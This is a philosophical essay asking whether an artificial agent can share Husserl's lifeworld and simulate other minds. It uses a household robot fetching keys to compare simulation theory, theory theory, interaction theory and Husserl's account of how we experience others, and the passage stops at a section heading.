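# Can an artificial agent share the human lifeworld and simulate other minds?

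## What do "lifeworld" and "mental simulation" mean, and what is being asked?

An artificial agent is a built system, with or without a robot body, that selects actions in response to its surroundings. Two philosophical views bear on how far such a system could join in human life. Phenomenologists following Edmund Husserl and Martin Heidegger hold that people understand one another against a shared background of bodily, practical and social life, the familiar world that Husserl called the lifeworld. Simulation theorists hold that a person understands others by using her own mind as a model of theirs. Both began as views about people, but each implies a condition that a machine might or might not meet.

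Suppose a household robot's camera picks up a woman who stops at the front door and pats her pockets. A human onlooker sees at once that she is looking for her keys, though she has not said so and, as far as he can tell, he has not reasoned his way to it. The robot fetches the keys from the kitchen table and brings them to her, as a considerate housemate would. How much the robot has in common with the housemate is a harder question, and even asking it properly requires some vocabulary from both traditions.

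### Phenomenology and the lifeworld

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of how things appear to someone who experiences them. According to the Interaction Design Foundation's *Phenomenology*, Husserl aimed to describe the basic structures of consciousness, the features that shape how objects appear to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* gives the example of someone who thinks that her passport is in the desk drawer, then opens the drawer and sees it there. She is aware of the same passport both times, but the passport itself is present to her only when she looks. Phenomenologists try to describe differences like this one. Husserl called the directedness of experience towards an object "intentionality". Fearing a dog and remembering a dog are both intentional in this sense, which has little to do with intending to act.

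Husserl developed the idea of the lifeworld most fully in his last book, *The Crisis of European Sciences and Transcendental Phenomenology* (1970, in English), which grew out of lectures he gave in 1935. The long discussion of the lifeworld is in the third part, which he never finished revising. He starts by criticizing Kant, who asked how an exact science of nature is possible but took for granted the everyday world in which scientists, their instruments and Kant himself already existed. Husserl wanted to examine that world in its own right.

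The lifeworld is pregiven: it is there before anyone raises a question about it. People can be wrong about many things in it. The woman at the door may believe that her keys are in her coat when they are on the table. But to discover her mistake, she has to rely on the coat, the table and the house, which she doesn't question while she searches. According to Husserl, every correction of an opinion presupposes a world that already exists, and within it something familiar and certain that conflicts with the mistaken opinion. Even unknown things are partly familiar. A visitor who has never seen this front door still knows what sort of thing a front door is.

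The lifeworld is also practical. People deal with what they find in it according to their interests, and they plan, value and use things long before they theorise about them. Their knowledge is as secure as their projects require. In Husserl's description, people find the lifeworld already there in their "living together", as one world for all of them, and they think, plan and act in it jointly.

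Husserl illustrates his claim that science rests on the lifeworld with Einstein's use of Albert Michelson's experiments and other researchers' repetitions of them with copied apparatus. These experiments depended on people seeing the marks on a scale and taking the scale to be real, not an illusion. Einstein also relied on Michelson himself, as anyone could meet him in ordinary life, and needed no psychophysical theory of him. So the physicist's "objective" world, which nobody perceives as such, rests on things that people do perceive, much as the idea of a geometrical straight line depends on the sight of a straight table edge. Dodd (2015), in *Lifeworld and science*, adds that Husserl looked to lived experience for the origin of basic logical concepts, such as negation. For example, the concept of "not" could come from experiences like reaching into a pocket for keys and finding only the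 lining.

The Einstein example shows only that people can understand one another without a scientific theory. Einstein may still have relied on a common-sense theory of Michelson, and the parties dispute whether ordinary understanding consists of such a theory.

Lifeworlds also differ from one society to another. Husserl notes that a traveller among strangers finds that their established facts are not the ones he knows from home. But he holds that all lifeworlds share a general structure, and that people everywhere can identify the same things by features such as shape and motion. People also learn much from others by growing up among them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Husserl wrote of the anonymous demands of custom, by which "one" holds the fork in such and such a way. A robot that tracks the shape and motion of objects shares something of the general structure,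 at least in its behaviour. It would have to learn a particular way of living to know that people lock their doors, mind being late and keep their keys in their pockets. Someone who says that a robot shares the human lifeworld could mean either the general structure or a particular way of living, and the keys scene requires both.

### The lived body

Husserl's lifeworld is a world for beings with bodies, and he used two German words for the body. *Leib* is the lived body, the body as its owner feels and moves it from within. *Körper* is the body as a physical thing, with a size and a weight. A human being has one body that is both. When a person's left hand touches her right, she feels the right hand as a surface, but she also feels the touch in her right hand. She can switch which hand does the touching.

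The lived body helps us perceive stable objects. As the woman walks round the kitchen table, its look changes with every step, but she takes these looks as views of one table that stays put. In Husserl's analysis, she can do so only because the views vary with her own movement. When she moves a certain way, she expects a certain side to come into view, and it does. He calls the awareness of such movement kinesthesis, and describes it as a series of things that "I" do, including holding still. The lived body is also the "here" from which everything else is near or far, left or right.

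A robot clearly has a *Körper*, a physical body, but it is harder to decide whether it could have a *Leib*, a lived body. Sensors in a robot's joints can register how its arm has moved, and its software can use the readings to predict how the camera image will change. That reproduces part of the pattern Husserl described. But he described it as experienced by someone who feels herself move, and the sensor readings don't settle whether the robot feels itself move. Examining the robot more closely would not obviously help, since Husserl thought that each of us perceives only her own body as a lived one. On his account, we perceive other people's bodies as physical bodies, and he had to explain how we come to take some of these as the bodies of other subjects.

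### Three ways of being in the lifeworld

Something can be part of our lifeworld in three quite different ways, so we learn very little from the claim that AI is now part of it, even though hardly anyone would dispute that claim.

A robot is in the lifeworld as a thing. People step round it, lend it to the neighbours and complain about its noise. Husserl distinguished cultural objects, which have a meaning for people, from mere bodies, and he would have counted the robot as a cultural object. A household robot is for helping about the house, as a coat is for wearing, and both belong to the lifeworld because of what people do with them.

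A robot can also change the lifeworld. Once it has fetched the keys every morning for a month, the woman may stop hanging them on their hook, and in that household, patting her pockets may come to mean that she is asking for them. Gouveia and Morujão (2024), in *Phenomenology and artificial intelligence*, cite the philosopher Don Ihde for the general thesis that technology is not neutral and shapes people's experience of the world. Noller (2022), in *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity*, likewise writes that digital media have become a deep part of daily life and transform the human lifeworld. But a thing can have such effects without experiencing anything. Scientific theories have no point of view, yet Husserl held that they too become part of the lifeworld once people have produced them.

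A subject, by contrast, is someone for whom there is a world, who experiences it, values things in it and has purposes there. Husserl says human beings are both "objects among objects" and "subjects for this world", and he regards the combination as a puzzle. To share the human lifeworld in the full sense, a robot would have to be a subject and have its world together with people. Husserl's remarks on scientists suggest what having a world together involves. Researchers normally work on a question jointly, agreeing and objecting, but they can also observe one another "disinterestedly", noting what a colleague thinks as a fact about him without joining in. Similarly, a robot that records "occupant is searching for keys" might observe the person without taking part in the shared task of getting out of the house.

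### Three accounts of understanding others

Philosophers and psychologists often call the ability to work out what others think and want "mindreading", and they have two main theories of it. According to theory theory, people understand others by applying knowledge about how minds work, much like their everyday knowledge of how physical things behave. The onlooker in the hallway knows that people leaving the house want their keys, and that people look for things where they believe them to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* explains that some theory theorists think children build up this knowledge much as scientists build theories, while others think it matures in an innate part of the mind.

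According to simulation theory, the onlooker needs little or no such knowledge because he can use his own mind as a model. He imagines being about to leave, finds himself wanting his keys, and attributes the same desire to her. In a more radical version, he imagines being her and needs no concepts of mental states. Simulation theorists disagree about how the process works and how alike the two minds must be for it to succeed.

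Mental simulation means using one's own mental processes, with pretend inputs, to work out what someone else thinks or will do. This is easily confused with what people often mean when they say that a chatbot merely simulates understanding, which is that it imitates the outward signs. A machine could be excellent at such imitation without ever using mental simulation, and in principle it could use mental simulation and still imitate poorly.

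The false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983, illustrates what both theories have to explain. In the best-known version, a child watches a puppet called Sally put a toy in one place and leave. A second puppet, Anne, then moves the toy, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it when she returns. Most four- and five-year-olds answer that she will look where she left it. Many three-year-olds name the place where the toy is now. The keys scene has the same structure if the keys are on the kitchen table. A robot that knows only where they are can fetch them, but it will not expect the person looking for them to keep searching her coat. A theory theorist would say that, to expect this, the robot needs to know that people act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false. A simulation theorist would say it needs to set aside what it knows and reason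 from her position.

Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a way of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Datteri (2026) argues that research on people's attitudes to robots has focused too much on the beliefs and desires and too little on the rationality. The criticism is fair, because we can't predict what a robot will do from its desire to reach the kitchen and its belief about where the kitchen is unless we also assume it will act sensibly on them. A person can take the stance with or without mental simulation, and taking it doesn't commit her to any view of how the robot works inside.

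Philosophers close to phenomenology have questioned whether people rely mainly on mindreading to understand each other in ordinary life. Interaction theorists hold that people mostly perceive what others are up to and respond directly, without theory or simulation. Husserl's own place in this debate is uncertain, so the phenomenological and simulationist traditions are not simply opposed. Froese and Gallagher have used his work to defend interaction theory, whereas Neemeh, who compares him with all three positions, finds him closest to simulation theory, though he differs from it in some ways.

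### Four questions about the robot and the keys

People see what is relevant in a scene like the one in the hallway without working it out, thanks to skills, habits and familiarity that philosophers call the background. Does the robot share the background that makes the scene intelligible? Can it simulate the woman? Can she understand it by simulating it? Does it intend anything when it fetches the keys? These questions can have different answers, so we can't answer yes to all four because the robot behaves like a good housemate, or no to all four because it is only a machine.

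The human onlooker shares the background with the woman if anyone does, but he need not have simulated her. He may simply have seen what she was doing, as interaction theorists would say. A robot might take the planning software that chooses its own actions, give it the pretended situation of a person at a locked door without a key, and get "search the pockets" as the output. It would then have used its own processes as a model of hers, at least in a thin sense. The robot could do this without being familiar with doors and keys, and without anything mattering to it, as Heidegger thought things must for anyone who has a world. Veronica Cibotaru, whose paper Gouveia and Morujão summarise, goes further and argues that human and artificial intelligence could remain distinct even if someone proved them identical in essence, because human intelligence is rooted in a lifeworld.

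Simulation can also be one-sided. The robot may simply have learned to associate patted pockets with fetching keys, with no model of the woman's mind. She may still predict it well by imagining what she would do in its place if she wanted to help. Conversely, a robot that modelled her accurately might choose its own route by battery level and floor friction, which she would struggle to predict.

Her success in predicting the robot would not show that it intends anything. In experiments that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published in 1944, people watched an animation of moving geometric shapes and almost always described the shapes as agents with motives and purposes, although the shapes had none. Datteri (2025), in *Folk-Ontological Stances Towards Robots and Psychological Human Likeness*, infers from Dennett's view that two people who ascribe the same mental states to a robot will, other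 things being equal, predict the same behaviour, even if only one of them believes the states exist. We therefore cannot tell from good predictions which of the two is right. (Dennett's defenders may reply that there is no further fact for the two to disagree about, but that is a claim about what intentions are and needs its own defence.) A robot could also intend something without understanding anybody. A dog that brings its lead to the door plausibly wants a walk, whether or not it understands its owner's mind.

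Some philosophers connect the questions by adding premises. If simulation works only between similar minds, and life among other people makes human minds what they are, then there is reason to expect a machine without such a life to simulate people badly. If only a subject can intend, then we need to know whether the robot is a subject before we can say what it was doing with the keys.

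## How does mental simulation work, and what must the two minds share?

Simulation theory in its present form dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed it as an alternative to theory theory. Alvin Goldman took up the theory in 1989. The three disagreed about what happens when someone uses her own mind as a model of another, and therefore about how alike the two minds must be.

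### Running one's own mind on pretend inputs

Gordon began with the way people predict their own behaviour. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes an example in which he imagines hearing footsteps from the basement and asks himself what to do. He changes only this one thing about the world, and still believes that footsteps there would probably mean an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. He then reaches a decision much as he would in reality, except that he doesn't act on it. He needs no theory of how he makes decisions, because he can make the decision in pretence.

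The same procedure works for other people. Suppose the onlooker in the hallway knows that the woman's keys are on the kitchen table, but she does not. He supposes that she wants to lock the door behind her and thinks her keys are in her coat, so he takes on that desire and belief in pretence. He feeds these pretend states into his own decision-making process, which produces a decision to search the coat. Simulation theorists say that the process runs "off-line", because he doesn't search a coat himself. He then ascribes the decision to her and expects her to keep looking there.

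Throughout, he has to keep his own knowledge out of the pretence. If he uses his belief that the keys are on the table, he will wrongly expect her to walk to the kitchen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes this as quarantining one's own mental states, and adds that preferences may need quarantining as well as beliefs. For example, someone wondering how an acquaintance will vote may at first find candidate A the obvious choice. If she then recalls things he has said, and even how he dresses, and tries to take on his point of view as an actor takes on a role, she may find herself choosing candidate B.

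Quarantining one's own knowledge and wishes takes effort, so simulation theorists predict that people will often attribute them to others. People do make such errors, including what psychologists call the curse of knowledge, the habit of assuming that others know what we know. But theory theorists also expect people to err towards the facts as they themselves see them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Alan Leslie, who favours the innate version of theory theory, holds that children attribute true beliefs by default and must inhibit that default to attribute a false one.

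### Goldman, Heal and Gordon on likeness

Goldman gave the clearest statement of the likeness condition in a 1989 passage that Davies quotes. One person's simulation of another will end in the right state if both people start in the same or corresponding states and then go through the same process, or a relevantly similar one. The simulator doesn't have to know what the process is. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, who defend theory theory, offered a comparison with engineering. An engineer who wants to know how an aeroplane will behave in certain weather can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or she can build a model and test it. In mental simulation, the simulator's own mind is the model, so there is no need to build one.

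Simulation can therefore go wrong in two ways. The pretend inputs may not match what the other person thinks and wants, or the simulator's decision process may differ from hers.

For Goldman, after running the process, the simulator must introspect the resulting state, recognise it as a decision or a desire, and judge that the other person is in a state of that kind. The simulator therefore needs concepts of mental states and a way of recognising his own. De Bruin (2010), in *Mind in practice*, objects that Goldman assumes the introspective mechanism without explaining it.

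Some of the best evidence for a shared process concerns disgust. In 2003, Bruno Wicker and colleagues scanned people's brains while they watched videos of disgusted faces and again while they inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially in both conditions. This alone shows only a correlation. But Huntington's disease damages the mechanism for disgust, among other things, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people who have it find it hard both to feel disgust and to recognise it in a face, even though their perceptual abilities and knowledge about disgust are intact. Because they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues, the philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that people use simulation together with theory. The findings suggest that reading disgust from a face in the usual way depends on being able to feel it. They are much weaker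 evidence about how the onlooker knows that the woman wants her keys.

Heal asks for a different kind of likeness. She calls simulation "co-cognition" and explains it, in a passage de Bruin quotes, as "the everyday notion of thinking about the same subject-matter". The onlooker can follow the woman's thinking about locks and keys because he can think about them himself. Heal limits this method to cases in which one thought gives a reason for the next. If I know that you want sushi and that you believe you can order it by phoning a certain restaurant, I can work out that you will phone. But if I know only that you have taken a certain drug, I can't work out how you feel without information about what the drug does to people. Heal leaves such cases to theory.

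*Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation* (Heal, 2009) also separates two claims that others had treated as one. The first is an a priori claim about how certain abilities of persons are related, and the second is an empirical hypothesis about the mechanisms underlying those abilities. Heal had earlier imagined a mind with two decision mechanisms that follow the same logical principles, one for real beliefs and desires and the other for pretend ones. If the second mechanism can simulate other people's decisions, simulation doesn't require reusing the mechanism that makes one's own. Defenders of reuse answer that one mechanism is more economical than two, and that separate mechanisms would make it hard to explain how people's real beliefs mix with their imagined ones.

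Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, reply to Heal that the word "simulation" covers too many processes for it to be useful to ask whether simulation theory is correct. They accept that some of these processes exist, such as "actual-situation simulation", but regard off-line simulation driven by pretence as controversial. Their advice is also useful for machines: we should ask which process a robot runs and what that process needs to give the right answer, rather than whether the robot "really simulates".

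Gordon's simulator imagines being the other person in that person's situation, rather than being himself in it. To simulate a Mr Tees, in Gordon's example, I shift my point of view until "I" refers to Mr Tees, and transform myself in imagination as an actor does. At that point I already represent his state of mind, without having to label it a belief or a desire. To say what he believes about something, I consider, within the pretence, how things are. To find out where the woman believes her keys are, the onlooker asks, as her, where the keys are, and the answer is "in my coat". Gordon takes this routine from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who noticed that people find out what they believe by looking at the world and not into themselves. Peter Carruthers objects that the routine works for belief but hardly for goals, decisions or fears. The objection seems right, since asking where the keys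 are will not reveal whether the woman is afraid of being late.

This version requires less initial similarity between the two minds because the simulator can adjust himself. It is unclear how much he can adjust, and Gordon's later work places more emphasis on what people share before any adjustment.

### Inverse planning, with numbers

In *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, Gordon (2025) restates his view in terms of "inverse planning", an idea he takes from Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. Planning goes from a goal to an action, so an observer has to work backwards from the action to the goal that most likely produced it. Baker and colleagues thought the observer does this by inverting a theory of how rational agents plan. Gordon thinks the observer inverts his own planner, trying out different goals in it to see which would have led him to act as the other person did.

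Baker and colleagues acknowledged that a simulation account would fit their data equally well. Gordon prefers that account mainly because it is economical, since a brain that already has a planner doesn't also have to store a theory of planning. That is a reason to take the proposal seriously, but brains need not work in the most economical way. Gordon also points to experiments in which watching another person move interferes with one's own movement, especially when the other person's movement is directed at a visible goal. This suggests that acting and interpreting compete for the same resources, but it doesn't show that the planner does the interpreting.

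A made-up example illustrates how inverse planning works and when it fails. Suppose the woman leaves the front door and walks to a drawer. The onlooker thinks she wants either her keys or a torch, and before she moves he gives each goal a probability of 0.5. He runs his own planner on both. If he wanted keys, he would go to the drawer with probability 0.8, and if he wanted a torch, with probability 0.2. The probability that she wants her keys, given that she went to the drawer, is then

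(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

But suppose the woman would really go to the drawer with probability 0.3 for keys and 0.7 for a torch. With her figures, the same calculation gives

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.3.

The onlooker reasons correctly, yet he is fairly confident of the less likely goal. Further watching can increase his error. If she goes to the drawer a second time, and we treat the two visits as independent given her goal, his confidence that she wants her keys rises to about 0.94, while the correct probability falls to about 0.16.

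The two planners don't have to be identical. If her real probabilities were 0.4 for keys and 0.1 for a torch, she would go to the drawer only half as often as he would, but the answer would still be 0.8, because it depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. To infer her goal, he needs a planner that matches hers on which goal the action favours and how strongly. He needs a closer match if he already knows her goal and wants to predict what she will do.

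Whether he can correct his mistake depends on its cause. If her figures differ from his because she keeps her torch in that drawer, he can add this as a pretend belief, run his planner again and get closer to the right answer. But if she chose where to go in a quite different way, as a robot might choose its route by battery level, no pretend belief about the contents of drawers would help. He would need to know how her planner works, which is the kind of knowledge that theory theorists say we have about minds.

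### A shared world as the starting point

Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, also considers three starting points for a simulator. The simulator could discard all his own beliefs and preferences, keep all of them, or keep them until he has reason to change some. Gordon defends the last. When we see someone step round a puddle, we say she did it because there was a puddle, and we mention her beliefs only if something is wrong. We use the same fact to plan our own steps and to interpret hers, without marking whose fact it is. Gordon calls this "agent-neutral coding" and compares it to video compression, where each frame starts as a copy of the one before and the system records only what has changed.

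When a man looking at his phone walks straight into a puddle, we represent his ignorance by "decoupling" the puddle from the planning we do on his behalf. To represent a false belief, we must also add something that is a fact only for the other person. For example, to predict that a woman will search her coat for keys that are on the table, we disconnect the fact that they are on the table and add the pretend fact that they are in the coat. Some of our own states do not carry over to others even by default. We don't expect a stranger to feel our toothache, and Gordon suggests that infants acquire "export prohibitions" on such states as they learn to tell themselves apart from others.

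People simulating someone else therefore carry over their whole world by default, including what things are for and which of them are frightening or attractive. Gordon thinks this worked well for most of human history, when people mostly dealt with others who had grown up in the same small group, but that it needs extensive correction between distant cultures. As evidence that people start from themselves and then adjust, he cites a study by Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell in which participants judged the preferences of strangers. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, responded more strongly the more a participant took the stranger to differ from herself. That fits his account, though people might produce the same response by working out their own and the stranger's preferences separately and comparing them.

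Gordon's shared world resembles Husserl's lifeworld in that people act in it without first asking whose world it is. But for Gordon, the sharing begins as a default in one person's planning system, which can hold even if the other party shares almost nothing. A person watching a robot may project her own world onto it as readily as onto another person.

### Does simulation collapse into theory?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Dennett's 1987 argument that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If I imagine that I am a suspension bridge in a high wind, how I imagine myself moving will depend on my knowledge of physics. Dennett asked why pretending to have your beliefs should be any different.

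Heal and Goldman replied that I am like you but not much like a bridge. In Goldman's terms, my simulation of the bridge is theory-driven, because my knowledge about bridges determines how it goes. My simulation of you can be process-driven, because a process like yours takes place in me, so I don't need a description of it. Frank Jackson objected that I must then assume you are like me, and that this assumption is itself a piece of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that you and I must be alike, but I don't have to believe that we are, just as salt needs no knowledge of chemistry to dissolve in water.

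This reply explains how simulation can succeed without theory, but not when a simulator should trust the result. In the drawer example, the onlooker's planner gave him 0.8 whether or not the woman's planner was like his. He can usually ignore this problem among people who live as he does, but with an unfamiliar machine he would need to know something about it before he could tell whether simulating it was a good idea.

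Davies considers a subtler threat. Theory theorists say that people know their psychological theory tacitly, as most speakers know the grammar of their language without being able to write it down. On some accounts of tacit knowledge, the simulator's decision process would embody a psychological theory if it took him from one state to the next in the same pattern in which one could derive conclusions from that theory.

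Davies answers by looking at what the pretend states are about. A psychological theory is about mental states, so applying it requires premises such as "she believes that the keys are in the drawer". A simulator pretends to believe that the keys are in the drawer. His premise is about keys and a drawer, and a process that works on such premises does not embody a theory of belief. This seems to me the better answer to Dennett, because it holds even where the simulator's reasoning has exactly the structure of a theory. Stich and Nichols conceded still more, accepting that if people interpret others with the same theory they use to make their own decisions, simulation theory is right, and that theory theory needs a theory stored somewhere else.

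The two views should also differ in the mistakes they predict. People who rely on a theory of psychology will make false predictions where that theory has gaps, whereas ignorance of psychology should not harm a simulator's predictions. In *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and colleagues therefore treat the "cognitive penetrability" of predictions, meaning whether they are affected by what the predictor knows or wrongly believes about psychology, as an experimental question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich and Nichols describe situations in which people systematically mispredict what others will do, although neither a different decision process nor wrong inputs seems a likely cause. A simulation theorist can reply that the inputs are wrong after all, because imagining a situation often leaves out the features that drive behaviour in it, but this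 has to be shown case by case. Most researchers now expect to need both theory and simulation, though they disagree on how much each contributes.

### Do people usually need either?

Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi, who both draw on phenomenology, reject the two camps' shared assumption that other minds are hidden and that we have to work out what is in them. According to their interaction theory, we can usually see what people feel and intend in their faces, gestures and movements, given the situation, and we respond to it. A friend who sees the woman patting her pockets holds the door open and says, "Kitchen table?" He has understood her well enough to help, and he may not have needed a model of her mind.

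Gallagher supports this with what he calls a simple phenomenological argument. If simulation were explicit and as common as Goldman claims, we would notice ourselves doing it, and in ordinary dealings with people we don't. Simulation theorists usually answer that the process is unconscious. But de Bruin points out that Goldman himself appealed to introspection when he wrote that we often seem to predict others by imagining ourselves in their shoes. He can't fairly dismiss introspection when it counts against him. Gallagher grants that introspective reports are unreliable, and relies instead on phenomenology as a disciplined study of the structures of experience. But studying experience can't rule out an unconscious process that makes the experience possible.

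The dispute over mirror neurons is similar. These brain cells are active both when a monkey grasps something and when it sees someone else do so, and studies suggest that humans have a comparable mechanism. Goldman and others treat their activity as unconscious simulation, while Gallagher thinks it is better described as part of perceiving the action. As of 2017, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no study had examined whether disrupting monkeys' mirror neurons impairs the animals' understanding of actions. Until we know what the cells contribute, we can't use them to choose between the two descriptions.

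Gallagher also argues that people are too diverse for simulation to be reliable. If I project the results of my simulation onto you, I may understand only myself in your situation. The phenomenologist Max Scheler had made the same complaint about inferring other minds by analogy with one's own. Simulation theorists reply that people perceive and reason in much the same way, and that where they differ, they do indeed make egocentric errors. This reply is convincing when we simulate someone locked out of a house, but less convincing when a parent understands that her toddler is terrified of the vacuum cleaner, since she isn't terrified of it and may never have been.

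Gordon is closer to the interaction theorists than Goldman is, because he agrees that we mostly explain what people do by pointing to the world and not to their minds. He still thinks we use our own planners when we do this. Interaction theory is most plausible when two people are together and doing the same thing. It has more trouble explaining how we understand people who are absent or mistaken. If someone has moved the keys without telling the woman, her face won't show where she is going to look for them, so an onlooker who wants to predict this has to consider that she doesn't know they were moved.

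### Mechanism, rationality or lived background?

Whether a machine could simulate a person, or a person a machine, depends on what the two must have in common. One possible requirement is a shared type of mechanism, meaning a physical structure such as a part of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adopts a definition on which my mental state simulates yours only if it resembles yours and I produced it by reusing the type of mechanism you used. A robot's planning software would not meet this definition, however well it predicted people.

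The requirement has a sensible purpose, which is to exclude cases like Rosanna, an imaginary super-reasoner who knows so much about vision that she can produce an image of a banana by reasoning alone. Her image may resemble what someone else sees, but she got it from a theory. A robot that ran its own planner on pretend inputs would not be reasoning from a theory in this way. Goldman's original condition mentions only a relevantly similar process, and the encyclopedia itself allows that a brain and a computer can carry out the same process, such as working out the grammar of a sentence. Requiring the same physical structure would settle the question about machines by definition. Mechanism may matter more for feelings. If people normally recognise disgust in a face using their own capacity for disgust, a machine without that capacity would have to recognise it some other way.

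Likeness of rationality, as Heal understands it, is easier for a machine to have, at least within a limited subject matter, but it isn't enough. The onlooker and the woman in the drawer example can both be perfectly rational and still differ, because they are used to different houses. A robot can work out by reason alone that someone who wants her keys will look where she thinks they are, but not that they might be in the pocket of yesterday's trousers, or that someone who is late enough may give up and leave the door unlocked.

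People know such things because they have lived in houses and been late. A machine might instead acquire them as information and add them to its simulations one at a time, as the onlooker could add the fact about the torch. This is compatible with Gordon's account, but his argument from economy then counts against the machine. He thinks simulation needs little information because people who live alike have little to correct. A machine that had to correct nearly everything would need so much information about people that it would, in effect, have a theory of them. Phenomenologists would add that the background is not a stock of facts. If they are right, a machine that lacked it could not make up the difference by adding facts.

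## Could a machine be experienced as another subject in Husserl's sense?

In *Cartesian Meditations* (1931), Husserl tried to explain how we experience someone as a subject in the first place, which is different from working out what she thinks or wants. The last of the five meditations answers the charge that phenomenology ends in solipsism, since someone who studies only her own experience seems to have no way of reaching anyone else. Husserl asked how we come to experience others at all, as Walsh explains in *Husserl on Other Minds*, and was not trying to prove that they have minds.

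Zahavi warns in *Husserl's Phenomenology* that Husserl aimed to show what other subjects contribute to our having an objective world, not to examine particular encounters between people. But Husserl also held that each analysis of this kind has a counterpart in psychology, so it is fair to apply his account to people in a hallway, and then to a robot.

### A body like one's own

Husserl begins by setting aside everything in a person's experience whose meaning refers to other subjects. If the onlooker in the hallway does this, he no longer experiences the keys on the table as keys, because people make keys to keep other people out. He still experiences their shape, colour and hardness. This goes further than imagining that a plague has killed everyone else, since the survivor would still live in a world that others could have experienced. Husserl calls what remains the sphere of ownness. The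 onlooker's own body stands out in it because he feels warmth and touch in that body and moves it directly, while he moves other things only by means of it. It is the only lived body he finds there, and the woman at the front door is so far just a physical body.

But her body resembles his, and Husserl thinks that only a resemblance could lead the onlooker to perceive it as a lived body too. It does so through pairing. When two similar things stand out together in someone's experience, he passively associates them, whether or not he notices, and each takes on some of the other's meaning unless something he perceives conflicts with it. Walsh borrows an example from the philosopher A. D. Smith, in which someone who has smelt one durian experiences the next as smelly before he has smelt it. In the hallway, one member of the pair is the onlooker's own body, which is always present to him, so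 he doesn't have to draw on a past occasion when he learned what a lived body is.

From where the onlooker stands, his own body does not look much like hers. Husserl replies that her body brings to mind how his own would look if he were at the door. So the onlooker takes her to see the hall as he would from the door, with the coats close by and the kitchen at the far end, rather than taking her for a duplicate of himself with the same view. In Husserl's phrase, she is there for him "such as I should be if I were there".

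The onlooker never has her view himself, but he is aware of it by appresentation, as someone who sees the front of a house is aware of its back. He could walk round the house to see the back, but he can't have her experience. If he could, Husserl argues, it would be part of his own experience, and the two of them would be one person. His lack of access is therefore part of what it means for her to be someone else.

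He can keep watching, though. He sees her hands as feeling for something and her eyes as looking, and he expects her next movements to fit. As long as her changing behaviour stays harmonious, it keeps confirming that she is a subject. If it becomes discordant, he experiences her body as what Husserl calls a "pseudo-organism". Husserl compares this with memory. Nobody can go back to yesterday morning, but recollections that agree with one another confirm what happened then. The onlooker also takes the woman to be looking at the same hall as he is, from another side. According to Husserl, such experiences turn the onlooker's surroundings into an objective world, one that is there for everybody.

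### Inference, simulation or perception?

John Stuart Mill explained our awareness of other minds as an inference from analogy. On his view, the onlooker knows that he pats his own pockets when he wants something in them, sees the woman do the same, and concludes that she has the same desire. According to Walsh, the psychologist Theodor Lipps objected that this inference is valid only if the woman is already psychologically like the onlooker, and Husserl in effect agreed.

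Husserl himself writes, "Apperception is not inference, not a thinking act." Apperception is his term for perceiving something as more than what strictly appears of it. Once a child understands what scissors are for, she sees the next pair as scissors at a glance, without recalling the first pair and comparing them. His claim rules out a conscious step of reasoning, but not the kind of unconscious process that many simulation theorists propose.

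Neemeh's *Husserlian Empathy and Simulationism* places Husserl near the versions of simulation theory that appeal to fast, unconscious mirroring, because both treat one's own body and mind as the model for the other's. But Neemeh points out that Goldman's simulator aims to duplicate the other person's mental process, whereas Husserl's perceiver neither pretends nor duplicates anything. Neemeh also reports that Froese and Gallagher, who side with interaction theory, cite Husserl's manuscripts for the idea that perceiving another person sets off a process in one's own capacity for movement that resonates with her intentions. Both readings rest on the same automatic bodily response, so their disagreement largely repeats the dispute over mirror neurons.

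Simulation has a clearer role once the onlooker perceives the woman as a subject. Husserl says that we understand someone's anger or cheerfulness from our own conduct in similar circumstances, and Gordon could accept this. But a person can simulate something without pairing with it. For example, a chess player may predict a program's move by asking what she would play in its position, without ever experiencing the program as another subject.

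Critics have mostly attacked the resemblance. Without mirrors, people cannot see their own eyes or the backs of their heads, so it is unclear how another person's body could look like one's own. Walsh describes several other bases that Husserl considered, including touch and, in a footnote to the second book of his *Ideas*, the experience of one's own voice. Husserl also wrote about expressive behaviour, and some commentators have developed this into an account in which two people's behaviour need only complement each other, as when one holds out a hand and the other puts the keys in it. Through repeated exchanges like this, each learns which movements express something. Which basis is right matters for machines because an engineer can give a robot a human voice without a human shape, or build a box on wheels that responds well to people.

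### The lady on the stairs

In the fifth of his *Logical Investigations* (1900–01), Husserl describes mistaking a thing for a person. A visitor to a waxworks meets a charming lady on the stairs who seems to know him. A moment later he realises that she is a wax figure, placed there as a joke. Husserl insists that until then the visitor perceived a lady, not a figure that he supposed to be one. Afterwards he perceives a figure that represents a lady.

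Husserl was writing about perception in general, three decades before the Fifth Meditation, but the later account explains the episode well. The colours and shapes on the stairs stay the same, but the visitor loses the appresented part, the lady's own view of him. Pairing took place, but nothing confirmed it, because the figure did not blink or move as a living woman would. The visitor now thinks that there was never anyone there, whereas if a real woman had collapsed in front of him, he might think that she had just gone away or died.

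### A robot in the hallway and a chatbot on a screen

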